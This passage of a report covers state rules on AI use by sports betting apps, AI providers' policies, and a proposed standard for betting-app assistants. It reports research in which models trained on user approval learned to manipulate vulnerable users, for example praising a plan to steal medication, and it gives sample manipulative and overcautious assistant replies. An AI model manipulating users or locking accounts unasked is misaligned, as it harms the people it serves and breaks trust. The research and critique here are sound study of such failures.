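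Massachusetts has restricted what betting companies may do with customer data since September 1, 2023, according to the law firm Hunton's *Massachusetts Sports Wagering and Data Privacy Regulations Take Effect*. The restrictions that matter most here are in section 257.02(3) of the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *205 CMR 257.00*. A company may not use a customer's personal or betting data to promote specific bets or offers based on:

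- a period in which the customer did not use the app
- the bets or accepted offers of other customers with a known or predicted social connection to this one
- the customer's communications with third parties
- the customer's actual or predicted income, debt, credit history, medical condition or occupation, among other things
- the customer's use of limits, cooling-off periods or other responsible gambling tools
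- any algorithm, AI or similar system that the company or its vendor knows or reasonably expects "to make the gaming platform more addictive"

The ban on using inactivity applies to win-back messages. A company that sends a free bet because a customer has been inactive for nine days has probably broken the rule. The rule might not cover a churn model that uses shrinking stakes to predict whether an active customer will stop betting. The ban on using limits prohibits a company from sending a customer a bonus because they have just raised their deposit limit. Customers cannot waive these protections, because section 257.02(3) has no exception for consent.

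The list omits recent losses, repeated deposits and growing stakes, which are the clearest signs of chasing losses in account data. Only two items on the list might prohibit free bets like those sent to 105 customers with repeated deposits in the earlier example. One is the medical item, since gambling disorder is a diagnosis and a company may not target people because a model predicts that they have it. But an uplift model doesn't label anyone as having the disorder.

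The item on addictive systems in the Massachusetts regulation depends on what the company knew or should have expected. The commission kept the words "reasonably expected" and included vendors, according to Vixio's *Massachusetts Signs Off On Sports-Betting Data Privacy Regulations*. A company can therefore be in breach even if a supplier built the model or no one recorded an obvious risk. Proving a breach would still be hard, because the regulation defines neither "addictive" nor "artificial intelligence", and a company that never measures harm creates little evidence of it. Risk models like the ones DraftKings shelved could have supplied that evidence, so a cautious legal department has a reason to be wary of them.

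Section 257.02(4), by contrast, requires companies to analyze customers' data to develop ways of helping problem gamblers, and to report to the commission at least every six months on the trends they see and their efforts to reduce addictive behavior. It sets no thresholds and doesn't require any particular response to a customer who shows signs of harm.

Before the commission approved the regulation, one opponent warned that it would stop companies from operating as they do in every other state and would reduce tax revenue, according to Vixio's *Massachusetts Approves Sports-Betting Data Privacy Regulation*. Three years later, DraftKings still takes bets in Massachusetts, so the warning was at least exaggerated.

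Staff of the Massachusetts Gaming Commission (2025) said at an October 2025 meeting that they knew of no American state that regulated VIP programs. Commissioner Paul Brodeur asked whether companies had to keep records of VIP hosts' contacts with customers, and staff answered that this depended on the company. He also asked whether seeking help with gambling could affect a customer's VIP status. The commissioners asked for more data and did not adopt any limits.

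### What Massachusetts asked the betting companies

On September 24, 2026, five days after the New York Times report, commission chair Jordan Maynard told staff to question DraftKings and survey every licensed betting company, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report*. According to 方, Brodeur found the newspaper's account disturbing but pointed out that the same kind of technology is common in retail.

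The commission sent its letter on October 9 and asked for answers by November 3. According to Mullan (2026), in *Massachusetts Sets AI Disclosure Deadline For Sportsbooks*, it wants itemized answers to detailed questions instead of general statements. The questions concern any software that uses data, statistics or machine learning to analyze information, flag patterns, make recommendations or influence decisions about:

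- customers and their betting
- promotions and marketing
- responsible gambling
- fraud and risk
- account management

The definition includes systems in which a person reviews or acts on the software's output. This matters for VIP programs, where software may list promising customers and a host invites them. The definition would also cover DraftKings' elasticity score, churn models, risk flags and embedded assistants.

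Answering is voluntary for now, and the commission has promised to keep the answers confidential and use them to develop its policy on AI. A month after the deadline, neither the answers nor a summary appears to be public. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but the public won't learn anything from the answers unless the commission publishes at least some totals, such as how many companies block offers to flagged customers.

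### New Jersey: ten triggers and three phases

New Jersey concentrates on finding customers at risk and responding to them. In October 2026 it wrote into regulation the automated triggers, three-phase response and account closures that its online gambling companies were already using, according to Tupikova (2026), in *New Jersey Makes Online Problem Gambling Triggers Mandatory*. The 2025 draft, summarized in Focus Gaming News' *New Jersey proposes mandatory responsible gaming rules*, had these ten specific triggers:

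1. Deposits of more than $10,000 in 24 hours
2. Deposits of more than $100,000 in 90 days
3. Three visits to the self-exclusion page in 30 days without completing the request
4. A request for a second cooling-off period within 45 days of the end of the first
5. Three increases in a row to any limit within seven days
6. Three canceled withdrawals in 10 days
7. More than $1 million staked in 90 days
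8. At least 50% more time logged in this week than in the preceding two weeks
9. Two sessions in a week that end with less than $1 in the account
10. Two sessions in a week with more bets than the session before

The draft also had two open-ended triggers, one for signs that the company identified and one for signs that the regulator added later. Tupikova describes the final version as softer than the draft and counts ten triggers. The state may have dropped the two open-ended triggers, or Tupikova may have left them out of the count.

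The deposit triggers are high. A customer could deposit $1,100 every day for 90 days, $99,000 in all, without setting off either one. Britain's planned financial risk assessments would start at £3,000 in deposits minus withdrawals over the same period.

Some of the behavioral triggers have the opposite fault and catch too many people. Trigger 9 would catch a customer who lost $300 over a weekend and emptied the account on both days, but also one who deposited $10 on two evenings and lost one bet each time. Trigger 10 is little better than chance. A customer who has three betting sessions a week, with the number of bets in each varying at random and never repeating, would set it off in half of all weeks. Companies will therefore flag many people who don't have a gambling problem, and someone will have to separate them from those who do.

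In the draft, that person is the "responsible gaming lead", who keeps a list of customers at risk. *NJ Online Gambling Rules Overhaul Seeks to Curb Addiction*, a page from an advocacy site, says that the lead can be an existing employee and that the state can ask to see the list. The company must not send marketing, promotions or invitations to gaming events to customers on the list. A customer can come off the list after a review if they set off no trigger for 180 days. A trigger starts a review but does not immediately block offers, so the free bets may continue until the company's own staff decide that the customer is at risk.

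The draft's response has three phases. In the first, the company contacts the customer by email or another method. In the second, it blocks further betting until the customer has watched a regulator-approved video about responsible gambling. In the third, the lead must speak to the customer by phone, video call or another approved method, and the company must suspend the account if it can't reach them.

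New Jersey leaves the conversation until last. The Norwegian trials suggest it should come first, because phone calls reduced gambling and a compulsory video did not. The suspension gives customers a strong reason to talk, which the Norwegian callers couldn't offer, but it also gives them a reason to say whatever will reopen the account.

According to Pearson (2026), in *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*, DraftKings has said it already follows New Jersey's thresholds. Yet it invited Pearson to try its VIP program the day after he had chased heavy losses. Either his betting had not yet set off a trigger, or the company's response did not stop its marketing.

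### New York: a proposed ban on AI-tailored offers

On October 9, 2026, the day Massachusetts sent its letter, New York's Gaming Commission formally proposed two rules. One would require betting companies to check in with customers who set off triggers much like New Jersey's. The other would bar companies from using AI to customize bonuses or bets. The AI ban would apply to every gambling licensee in the state, not only betting apps, according to *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers* (Tupikova, 2026).

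The commission had published a draft in March and taken comments until May 15. Gaming Intelligence reported that the draft covered personalized promotions, suggested wagers and suggested wager amounts. The draft let companies use AI to monitor betting for signs of a gambling problem, according to Legal Sports Report's *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets*. It included New Jersey's ten triggers and an eleventh, for deposits from more than two sources in 24 hours. The extra trigger is sensible because using several payment methods is among the signs that predict self-exclusion.

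Neither rule is in force. State law gives the public at least 60 days to comment on a formal proposal, and the commission can revise the text afterward. Its chair, Brian O'Dwyer, told betting companies that they were "on notice" and might not like the commission's solution if they did not solve the problem.

A leading advocate told Pearson that the rules were "nothing more" than "the appearance of reform". The most detailed criticism comes from *New York Wants Sportsbooks To Pursue You More Sustainably* (2026), an advocacy site's commentary on the March draft. It objects that:

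- the deposit triggers are far above the point at which gambling harms most people
- each company counts only its own customers' deposits, so people can switch apps, or cross into another state, without setting off a trigger
- companies have discretion over whether to intervene, although they might have to keep records for seven years of why they judged a customer not to be at risk
- the state takes 51% of the companies' winnings in tax, which gives it a reason to go easy on them

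These are fair points. At a 51% tax rate, New York would collect $153 of a customer's $300 loss. Even so, the commentary recommends that the state adopt the rules.

It doesn't discuss the AI ban, which would probably change the apps more than the triggers would. An assistant such as FanDuel's AceAI could presumably still tell customers how many points a player had scored, but it could not suggest a parlay or a stake to any customer, flagged or not. In Britain, no rule clearly stops an assistant from giving a betting tip to a customer whom software has flagged.

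### Bills in Congress and the states

The SAFE Bet Act, which Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2024, would set national minimum standards for sports betting. It would stop companies from using AI to track individual customers' betting, generate personalized promotions or create betting products. It would also require affordability checks and deposit limits. The bill was still pending at the end of 2025, and its prospects were unclear, according to the advocacy page *Sports Betting And Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

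Two Illinois bills stalled in 2025. SB 2398 copied the SAFE Bet Act's three restrictions on AI and mentioned bets on single moments in a game as an example of an AI-generated product. HB 1565 would have barred companies from collecting data with "the intent to predict how the participant will gamble". Oklahoma's HB 1537, which resembled SB 2398, also stalled. In New York, one bill would ban push notifications and texts from betting apps. Another, according to BillTrack50's summary, would ban using AI to track customers' gambling habits or to personalize promotions based on them.

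The bills could do harm if they passed as described, because software cannot find a customer who is chasing losses without tracking that customer's bets. Read literally, a ban on tracking would outlaw risk flags along with uplift scores. HB 1565 has the same problem, since a model that predicts harm also predicts how someone will gamble. New York's regulator avoided this by exempting AI that detects problem gambling from its ban, and lawmakers could add a similar exception.

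In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to block state laws on AI. It relies on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal funding, and its critics call it unconstitutional. New York's proposed ban names AI, so it would be an obvious target if the federal government ever challenged gambling rules. New Jersey's triggers are much safer from such a challenge, because a rule about three canceled withdrawals applies regardless of the software used to count them.

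### Inquiries and lawsuits

Blumenthal, Tonko and Representative Valerie Foushee have also been asking betting companies about their VIP programs. The FanDuel letter and DraftKings reply described earlier were responses to this inquiry, and both left out figures the lawmakers had requested. Companies are not required to answer a written request from members of Congress. The inquiry has led to no official finding against either company.

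Lawsuits could force companies to disclose more. In April 2025 the city of Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel under its consumer protection law, alleging that they used customer data to find people with gambling problems and kept them betting with bonuses. On September 30, 2026, customers filed a proposed class action against DraftKings in federal court in Boston. According to Law360, they allege that the company uses AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose, then entices them with promotions to increase its revenue. ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026) reports that DraftKings denies wrongdoing. No court appears to have decided whether the allegations in either case are true.

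The Boston case is a proposed class action, so a judge must agree that the customers' claims have enough in common before they can sue as a group. Betting apps' terms of use also commonly send disputes to private arbitration, which can end a class action before the court considers the evidence. If the case survives, the customers will have to prove what DraftKings knew. They could show fairly easily that a model ranked people by expected losses, since a former analyst has described one. Showing that the company used it to pick out vulnerable people is harder. But the customers' lawyers could demand the model's inputs and the list of people who received offers, and comparing that list with later self-exclusions would provide much better evidence than anything now public.

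### Banning tailored offers or requiring detection

The three states now have, or propose, quite different protections:

| State | Duty to look for customers at risk | Limits on tailored offers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Analyze data and report every six months, with no set triggers | No offers based on inactivity, use of limits or certain other grounds | In force since 2023 |
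| New Jersey | Ten triggers and a three-phase response | No marketing to customers listed as at risk (2025 draft) | Mandatory since October 2026 |
| New York | Triggers much like New Jersey's | No AI-tailored offers, suggested bets or suggested stakes | Proposed in October 2026 |

A ban on tailored offers protects people whom software has not flagged. In the earlier example of 100,000 customers, the risk model missed 900 of the 3,000 who had a gambling problem, and a rule that relies on detection would not protect those 900.

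A ban also changes which offers are profitable. In the example with 1,000 customers, the company made about £714 by sending a free bet to the 105 customers its model picked. Without a model, it could only send the free bet to everyone or no one. Sending it to everyone would earn £1,405 from the customers at risk and lose £2,574 on the rest, so the company would drop the offer.

Companies could get around this by designing offers that are open to everybody but would go mostly to the kind of customer the model would have chosen. An example is a free bet for anyone who deposits three times in one evening.

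A carefully drafted ban would stop little helpful personalization. An app doesn't promote a bet when it tells customers they have lost $1,200 this month, suggests a lower deposit limit or turns off their notifications. New York's wording causes a problem when an assistant suggests a smaller stake. If a customer who usually bets $20 asks to place $200 and the assistant proposes $20 instead, it has suggested a wager amount. An exception for suggestions that reduce betting would solve this. Customers without a gambling problem would lose some convenience, such as a first screen that automatically puts their team's matches at the top, but an app could still do this by asking them to pick a team.

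Defining AI is harder. If the definition covers only machine learning, a company can train a model, see which customers it selects, and write an ordinary rule to select them instead. The rule "Send a free bet to anyone who made several deposits in one evening last week" uses no machine learning, and it would reach the same 105 customers. A definition as broad as the one in the Massachusetts letter covers that rule, but it also covers a program that emails everyone a free bet on their birthday.

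It would be better for a rule to define the offers it covers than the software behind them. It could cover any offer whose recipients, size or timing depend on a customer's betting record, whether the company uses a neural network, a spreadsheet or a VIP host to decide. Much of the Massachusetts list already works this way. Its ban on using inactivity, for example, applies no matter how the company detects it. Adding recent losses, repeated deposits and growing stakes to that list would cover the most dangerous cases without anyone having to decide what counts as AI.

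Detection rules do not require a definition of AI, because a regulator can check from the records whether an account passed a threshold and what the company did next. They are also the only way to get a customer a phone call, a forced pause or a suspension. A ban on tailored offers does not stop someone who is chasing losses without being prompted. The two approaches work best together, and of the three states, New York comes closest to adopting both.

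### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, such as $1 if a team wins on Sunday. For the buyer, this is much like a bet. But the companies that run these markets are regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator, and argue that state gambling law does not apply to them. If they are right, neither New Jersey's triggers nor New York's proposed AI ban would bind them. Robinhood, the share-trading app behind the Cortex assistant, was in litigation with Massachusetts officials by October 2025.

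In letters sent in November 2025, Massachusetts told its licensed betting companies that they could not offer sports contracts in the state, themselves or through an affiliate, or send customers there to such contracts. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission (2025) noted that the letters did not cover sports contracts offered outside the state. The letters went only to licensed betting companies, so they do not bind a prediction market that has never held a betting license.

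The gap matters most for customers whose betting companies follow the rules. Someone in New Jersey whose account is suspended after the third phase could open a prediction-market app the same evening. The new app would have no record of the triggers and no duty under state gambling rules to look for them. It also would not block offers unless federal rules required it to.

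## What an assistant in a betting app should do

The betting company pays for the assistant in its app and writes its instructions, so a customer who asks it for help after a weekend of losses is relying on software whose owner profits if they keep betting. British and Australian rules don't clearly specify when an assistant must stop giving tips, and New York's proposed ban is not yet in force. For now, an assistant's behavior depends mostly on the betting company's instructions and on what the company that makes the underlying language model allows.

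### What a business can tell a model to do

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave. It puts a few fixed rules from OpenAI first, then the instructions of the business that built the app, then the user's requests. Many of OpenAI's other rules are defaults that a business or a user can change. For example, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model should refuse to help make a bomb whatever the user wants, but its rule against abuse generally doesn't apply if a user asks to be roasted.

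By default, the assistant should not lie, or withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, unless it has explicit instructions to. In one example, a company has told a bot called Fred to deflect questions about whether it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI marks as correct a reply in which Fred says it isn't sure. A betting company could presumably give its assistant a similar instruction to deflect questions about the margin on a parlay. OpenAI notes that misleading people with its models may break its usage policies, but any dispute over that would be between OpenAI and the betting company, and it would be settled after the customer had placed the bet.

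Two other rules seem to fit a betting app, but neither covers the betting company's interests. The assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda or seek revenue for OpenAI or any other model provider. In the revenue rule's example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should reply that the free plan may be enough. The betting equivalent would be to tell a customer who is short of money that they may be better off not betting tonight. The assistant may politely push back like this when a request goes against the user's interests, but it doesn't have to.

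OpenAI gives businesses this much freedom partly because it expects those that restrict users too tightly to "be less competitive in an open market". That reasoning fits a betting app less well than a recipe app, because a customer who is chasing losses may well prefer the app that helps them do it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update to the Model Spec, but the main changes concern teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, not businesses whose interests conflict with their users'.

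Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a different limit. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets a business restrict what Claude does for users but not use it to "actively work against the very users it's interacting with". Whatever the business instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should also not manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency.

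Some instructions from a betting company would be easy to judge by this test. "Build a parlay for anyone who asks" neither restricts nor deceives customers. "Tell customers who are losing that their luck is due to turn" is a harmful lie, and Claude should ignore it. An instruction not to discuss emotionally difficult topics is harder to judge, although Anthropic itself uses it as an example of a harmless instruction. In a betting app, it would cover a customer who writes that they have lost their rent money. Claude would still have to say that it couldn't talk about this here, but it might then go back to discussing football. It might instead stop suggesting bets, since Anthropic lists "enabling unhealthy patterns" among the things people generally recognize as corrosive. But Claude would make that decision anew in each conversation, so neither the betting company nor a regulator could rely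 on it.

Both documents describe how the models are meant to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match its own.

### Whether providers allow gambling products

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, list "real money gambling" as a prohibited use without further detail. The ban surely covers an assistant that builds a parlay and adds it to the bet slip, but it is less clear whether it covers one that only answers questions about withdrawals, or software that scans messages for signs of distress. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners for uses it considers beneficial. The policies also prohibit exploiting people's vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) keep online casinos and sportsbooks out of shopping in ChatGPT.

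Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not mention gambling or categorically prohibit any industry, so a betting company can use Claude if it follows the general rules. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Under it, the company may not exploit people because of their economic situation, for which Anthropic gives predatory lending as an example, or use manipulative techniques that impair decisions. A chatbot that talks to the public must disclose that it is an AI. Software may infer people's emotions only for medical or safety reasons, so the company could search customers' messages for signs of distress but could not use the results to time a free bet.

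The policy requires a qualified person to review a personalized recommendation to buy a specific investment product before it reaches the customer. This requirement doesn't cover bets, so an assistant can recommend a four-match parlay without review. A prediction-market contract on one of those matches might need review, depending on whether it counts as an investment product.

Model providers' policies cannot protect customers on their own. A betting company that dislikes a provider's policies can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, where the provider can't see the conversations. Customers need a standard that applies whichever model the company uses.

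### A proposed standard

The proposed standard below sorts customers into four levels by the signs of problem gambling in their accounts and messages. It is not a summary of existing law.

| Level | What the assistant says | What it stops doing | What it offers | What it hands to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signs | Answers questions, and gives the chance of winning and the margin with any bet it suggests | Never suggests a bet, a parlay or a bigger stake unless asked | A deposit limit, at registration and on request | Anything the customer wants to discuss with staff |
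| Weak signs | States facts about the customer's own betting, such as tonight's deposits | Suggesting parlays, in-play bets or stakes above the customer's usual one; mentioning offers | A lower limit or a time-out | The account, for review within a few days |
| Strong signs | Explains that it won't suggest bets, and why | All bet suggestions and offers; placing bets | A withdrawal, a time-out, self-exclusion, a helpline | The case, for a phone call by the next day |
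| Danger to life | Asks whether the customer is safe, and gives a crisis line and the emergency number | All talk of betting | To stay in the conversation until a person joins | The conversation, immediately |

A risk flag from software or a single ambiguous remark counts as a weak sign of problem gambling. A sign is strong if the customer says they are chasing losses, betting borrowed money or money they need for essentials, hiding their gambling, or unable to stop, or if their account activity meets the company's definition of a strong indicator of harm.

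The company should store the customer's level on their account, outside the chat. CNET's test suggested that a chatbot can lose track of a disclosure amid a lot of talk about betting, and a new chat would start with no record of it. The assistant can raise a customer's level, but only trained staff should be able to lower it from "strong signs".

At the first level, the assistant should suggest bets only when asked, because customers rarely see how a parlay raises the margin. In the earlier example, it rose from 4.5% to 16.8%. The assistant should also never present its picks as likely to be profitable, since every model tested in KellyBench lost money on average. Prompting customers to set a limit when they register can't replace the later steps, because it didn't reduce losses in the Åland trial.

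Most software flags are wrong, so the assistant must respond to weak signs in a way that a customer without a problem would barely notice. Facts about the customer's own betting seem to work better than general warnings. The assistant should not reveal a risk score, because personalized feedback worked less well when it included one.

When a customer shows strong signs of problem gambling, the standard extends the British rule against marketing and new bonuses to betting tips. The customer then gets a phone call, because calls reduced losses far more than letters in the Norwegian trial, and no published trial shows that a chatbot can do the same.

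The assistant should not decide by itself to lock an account. Under OpenAI's rules, an assistant must stay within the scope that the user and the business have agreed, even if stepping outside it "seems to be in the user's best interest". Any compulsory pause, such as the one-hour break after ten deposits that stopped many British customers from gambling for the day, should come from a fixed company rule, and staff should decide on longer suspensions. Fanatics already works roughly this way. Its head of responsible gaming told the Washington Examiner that its software doesn't act autonomously and that staff decide whether to suspend a customer.

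Both providers' documents set their firmest rules for the last level, when a customer may be at risk of self-harm. OpenAI's rule against encouraging self-harm is fixed, and it applies even if the user hasn't stated the danger but context strongly suggests it. In OpenAI's example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, and the right reply expresses concern and urges them to contact a crisis line. A customer who writes that nothing will matter after tonight's match needs the same response. Under OpenAI's mental health guidance, the assistant must also never change the subject or end the conversation. It should give the crisis line for the customer's country, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain. British guidance already requires companies to have a process for escalating talk of self-harm.

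### Rules that apply at every level

The assistant should say at the start of a chat that it is an AI run by the betting company. If a customer asks whose side it is on, it should answer that the company makes money when customers lose. Sportsbet's imitation football commentator, reportedly trained to promote the company "subtly", would break this rule.

When a customer asks, the assistant should truthfully give the odds, the margin and the customer's own losses over any period, including losses on casino games. Few customers know how much they have lost, and the figure can distress those with a gambling problem, so the assistant should offer help along with it.

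If a customer asks for self-exclusion, the assistant should carry it out at once, with no free bet, survey or request to reconsider. It shouldn't suggest a spending limit or a time-out instead, since people can end up choosing the weaker tool over a complete block. The assistant should also offer to register the customer with the national self-exclusion scheme, if there is one, because exclusion from one app doesn't stop them from betting on others.

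The assistant should lower a limit immediately when asked but never help to raise one after losses. This applies to nearly every request for an increase, because customers usually reach a deposit limit after losing what they deposited. They can still raise it themselves on the settings page, subject to any waiting period. In the Åland trial, customers who later raised or removed their limits lost more than those who kept them. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to be warier of instructions that unlock behavior than of instructions to be more cautious.

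Finally, the company must never let its marketing systems use what a customer discloses. Shakeri, the public health researcher, warned in the Washington Examiner article that a model built to detect risky behavior could be repurposed to find out who responds most to promotions. Britain already bars companies from using financial risk assessments commercially, and Massachusetts bars offers based on a customer's use of limits. A disclosure still has to stop the marketing, so the assistant can send the marketing system an instruction to stop without giving a reason. The company can keep that instruction out of the data that trains its uplift and churn models. Otherwise the models could learn that customers whose marketing was blocked are profitable once the block ends.

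Customers should also know who will read what they write. *AI Chatbots in Gambling Recovery*, from the New Jersey helpline 800-GAMBLER, lists anonymity as an advantage of chatbots but warns that AI companies don't have to meet the confidentiality standards of licensed professionals. An assistant in a betting app doesn't offer anonymity either, because the betting company has verified the customer's identity. When a customer starts to disclose something serious, the assistant should tell them that trained staff will see it and that an outside helpline is confidential.

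### A customer who wants to win back £400

Suppose a British customer has lost £400 since Friday. On Saturday evening, with £60 left in the account, the customer tells the assistant about the loss and asks for a parlay to win it back.

£400 is a large loss. At the average margin Forrest and McHale found, a sports bettor at the threshold of the top 5% by money staked would expect to lose about £295 in a year. The standard treats one message about chasing losses as a strong sign of a gambling problem, though not proof of one, because the customer is asking to chase a loss and the response does little harm if they turn out to be fine.

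A bad reply might be: "Let's turn this around! Four favorites kick off at 8, and £32.50 on all of them gets you the whole £400 back. Be quick, these odds won't last. Please gamble responsibly." The arithmetic is correct at the odds of the earlier four-match parlay. But even with the warning at the end, the reply rushes the customer and leaves out that the bet loses 15 times in 16. It also adopts the customer's goal of getting back to zero, and goals of that kind led to bad results in the experiments with gambling language models.

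The parlay itself would cost the customer only £5.47 on average. The danger is that they try to win back a loss with more parlays. If they stake enough each time to recover everything lost so far, there is a 49% chance that the first eleven parlays all lose, which would leave them £945 down.

An overcautious reply might be: "I can't discuss betting with you. Chasing losses is a symptom of gambling addiction, and our system has rated you high risk. I have locked your account. Please seek professional help." This reply diagnoses the customer from a single message, discloses the risk score, and locks the account without the customer's agreement or a rule that calls for it. It also doesn't answer the question or mention the £60. The customer learns that being honest gets people locked out, and can open another app within minutes.

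A good reply might be: "I won't pick a bet to win back the £400. A £32.50 parlay that could win that much would lose about 15 times in 16, and you'd then be £432.50 down. I can send the £60 you still have here back to your bank now. I can also lock the app until Monday, or help you exclude yourself from every licensed betting site. Was the £400 money you needed for something else?"

The assistant refuses first, so the customer doesn't have to guess whether it is helping. Anthropic similarly lets Claude decline part of a task but not quietly do it badly. The assistant gives the chance of losing as its reason, not the customer's character. The withdrawal makes the money harder to gamble later that evening, and the time-out covers the rest of the weekend, when the customer is most likely to chase losses. The question at the end lets the customer mention rent or a loan without admitting to a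 problem. Staff will phone on Sunday whatever the customer answers, and the assistant should mention this in its next message.

If the customer replies that the money was for fun and asks again, the assistant should still decline to pick a bet that night. It can quote the price and margin of a parlay the customer builds, and the customer can still place bets unless a company rule has paused the account. If the customer replies that it was the rent, the assistant should offer self-exclusion again, give a helpline number and ask staff to call the customer that evening. If the customer replies that it doesn't matter anymore, the assistant should stop discussing money and ask whether they are safe.

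### Adult choice

One argument against this standard is that betting is legal and most people who bet have no gambling problem. An adult who knows the odds may decide that £5.47 is a fair price for an evening's betting, and plenty of other entertainment costs more. The providers' own documents support this view. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as wanting Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", and OpenAI wants its models to respect the user's final decision. Anthropic also warns against lecturing and excessive caution.

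Under this standard, the customer can still place the bet, but the assistant declines to choose it. This is paternalistic, since an assistant that built a parlay on Friday refuses on Saturday because of one sentence. The dispute is over whether the request reflects what the customer wants overall or only at that moment. Anthropic suggests asking whether the person "would endorse" their reliance on Claude "on reflection". Many people who chase losses would not, and some have tried repeatedly to stop. A deposit limit the customer set on Monday is also an adult's choice, and a good assistant should not help undo it on Saturday night.

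Nobody can be sure what a particular customer will think later, so the assistant should refuse tips only briefly, and a person should review the refusal soon. Refusing tips for months because of one message would be hard to justify.

### The harm of wrong flags

A wrong flag can embarrass a customer, take away a service they enjoy and leave a false suggestion of addiction in the company's records. How much harm wrong flags do depends on what triggers each level. Clear statements in chat messages should produce far fewer wrong flags than account data does, so the standard treats an ordinary model flag as a weak sign. A company should place someone at the strong level based on account data alone only if it uses a much stricter cutoff.

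British companies already restrict some winning customers, and companies could misuse problem-gambling flags as an excuse for doing so. To prevent this, the company should record the evidence for each flag and show it to the customer on request.

An overly strong response can also discourage customers from disclosing a gambling problem. FanDuel permanently excludes any customer who discloses one. This policy is simple, hard to evade within one app and better than sending the customer a bonus. But customers who know about it have a reason to keep quiet, and would then lose the chance of help. More people would probably come forward if disclosure led first to a call from trained staff, with tips and offers stopped in the meantime. No published study compares the two approaches.

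### Whether an assistant should suggest bets to anyone

Some people would go further and stop assistants from suggesting bets at all, as New York's proposed rule would. Detection misses some people with a gambling problem, and the proposed standard would let an assistant suggest parlays to them on request. Nearly every bet it could suggest loses money on average, and the company that profits from those losses writes the assistant's instructions. A ban is also much easier to check than a rule that depends on how a customer is feeling.

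The main counterargument is that customers will get tips somewhere, perhaps from independent services that can't see their accounts. An assistant in the app can at least see their deposits and stop giving tips when the pattern suggests a problem. Some customers also want help that could reduce their losses, such as finding the bet with the lowest margin on a match they were going to bet on anyway.

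The case for banning bet suggestions is stronger than the case against. Without them, customers can still get statistics, prices and explanations of the bookmaker's margin, and there is no good evidence that an assistant's suggestions improve anyone's results. The argument that customers would switch to tipping services would be stronger with evidence, but no study appears to have tested it. A company could settle much of the question by giving suggestions to a random half of its customers and publishing how much each half lost. Until one does, an assistant limited to facts is the safer choice. The first two levels of the proposed standard are a fallback for places that allow suggestions.

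### Whether a betting company would deploy such an assistant

The immediate cost of the strong level looks small. In the earlier example, messages from 79 customers a month would trigger it, 60 of them correctly. If each customer would otherwise have chased losses with £600 in parlays, the company would give up £90 per customer, or about £7,100 a month. At the average spending in Forrest and McHale's data, an app with 100,000 customers brings in about £2.1 million a month, so the company would lose about a third of 1% of its revenue.

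This standard costs a company little only because few customers write such messages. A standard that worked well for all at-risk customers would cost far more, because they supply a disproportionate share of revenue. A company therefore has a reason to adopt the standard, advertise it and define strong signs so narrowly that it seldom applies.

Companies also have reasons to go along with it. Helping people cut down doesn't necessarily drive them away, since nearly everyone in the Norwegian trial was still a customer a year later. A transcript of an assistant selling a parlay to someone who has just lost their rent money would be damaging in court or in a license review. Some companies may not have thought about it. Ghaharian, the Las Vegas researcher, told the Washington Examiner that gambling companies might not know that customers are using these tools or what the risks are. He wants regulators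 to require safety evaluations of any language model that deals with customers.

Regulators could also make refusing to help customers chase their losses a license condition for every betting company. If only one app refuses, some of its customers will move to an app that does help, and the first company will lose the revenue without protecting them. Britain could introduce this condition by adding bet suggestions to its existing rule on marketing and bonuses.

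## How to train an assistant to behave this way

A betting company that adopts such a standard needs both written instructions and training to get a language model to follow it. The most important kind of training here is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to the same message and a scoring system gives each a score, called a reward. The software then adjusts the model to write more replies like the high-scoring ones. If the rewards don't match what the company intended, the model learns to write replies that score well instead of the replies the company wanted.

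### What models learn from approval and sales

Users' ratings are an obvious reward because they are free to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training on user approval. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and rewarded it for satisfying simulated users, whose satisfaction another model rated from 1 to 10. In one set of conversations, users discussed a personal problem such as drinking, smoking or gambling. Some were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. The others preferred sensible advice.

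The model learned to encourage the gameable users and kept giving everyone else sensible advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for more cards. The model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

Adding standard safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but it also led to subtler tactics. For example, a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

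In the main experiment, each user's profile contained hints about how easily the chatbot could influence them. When Williams and colleagues made the profiles differ only in favorite color, the model learned which color to target. When they removed the profiles and made the opening messages identical, it inferred from the conversation whom to manipulate, though with many errors. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with easily influenced users and 20% of conversations with other users.

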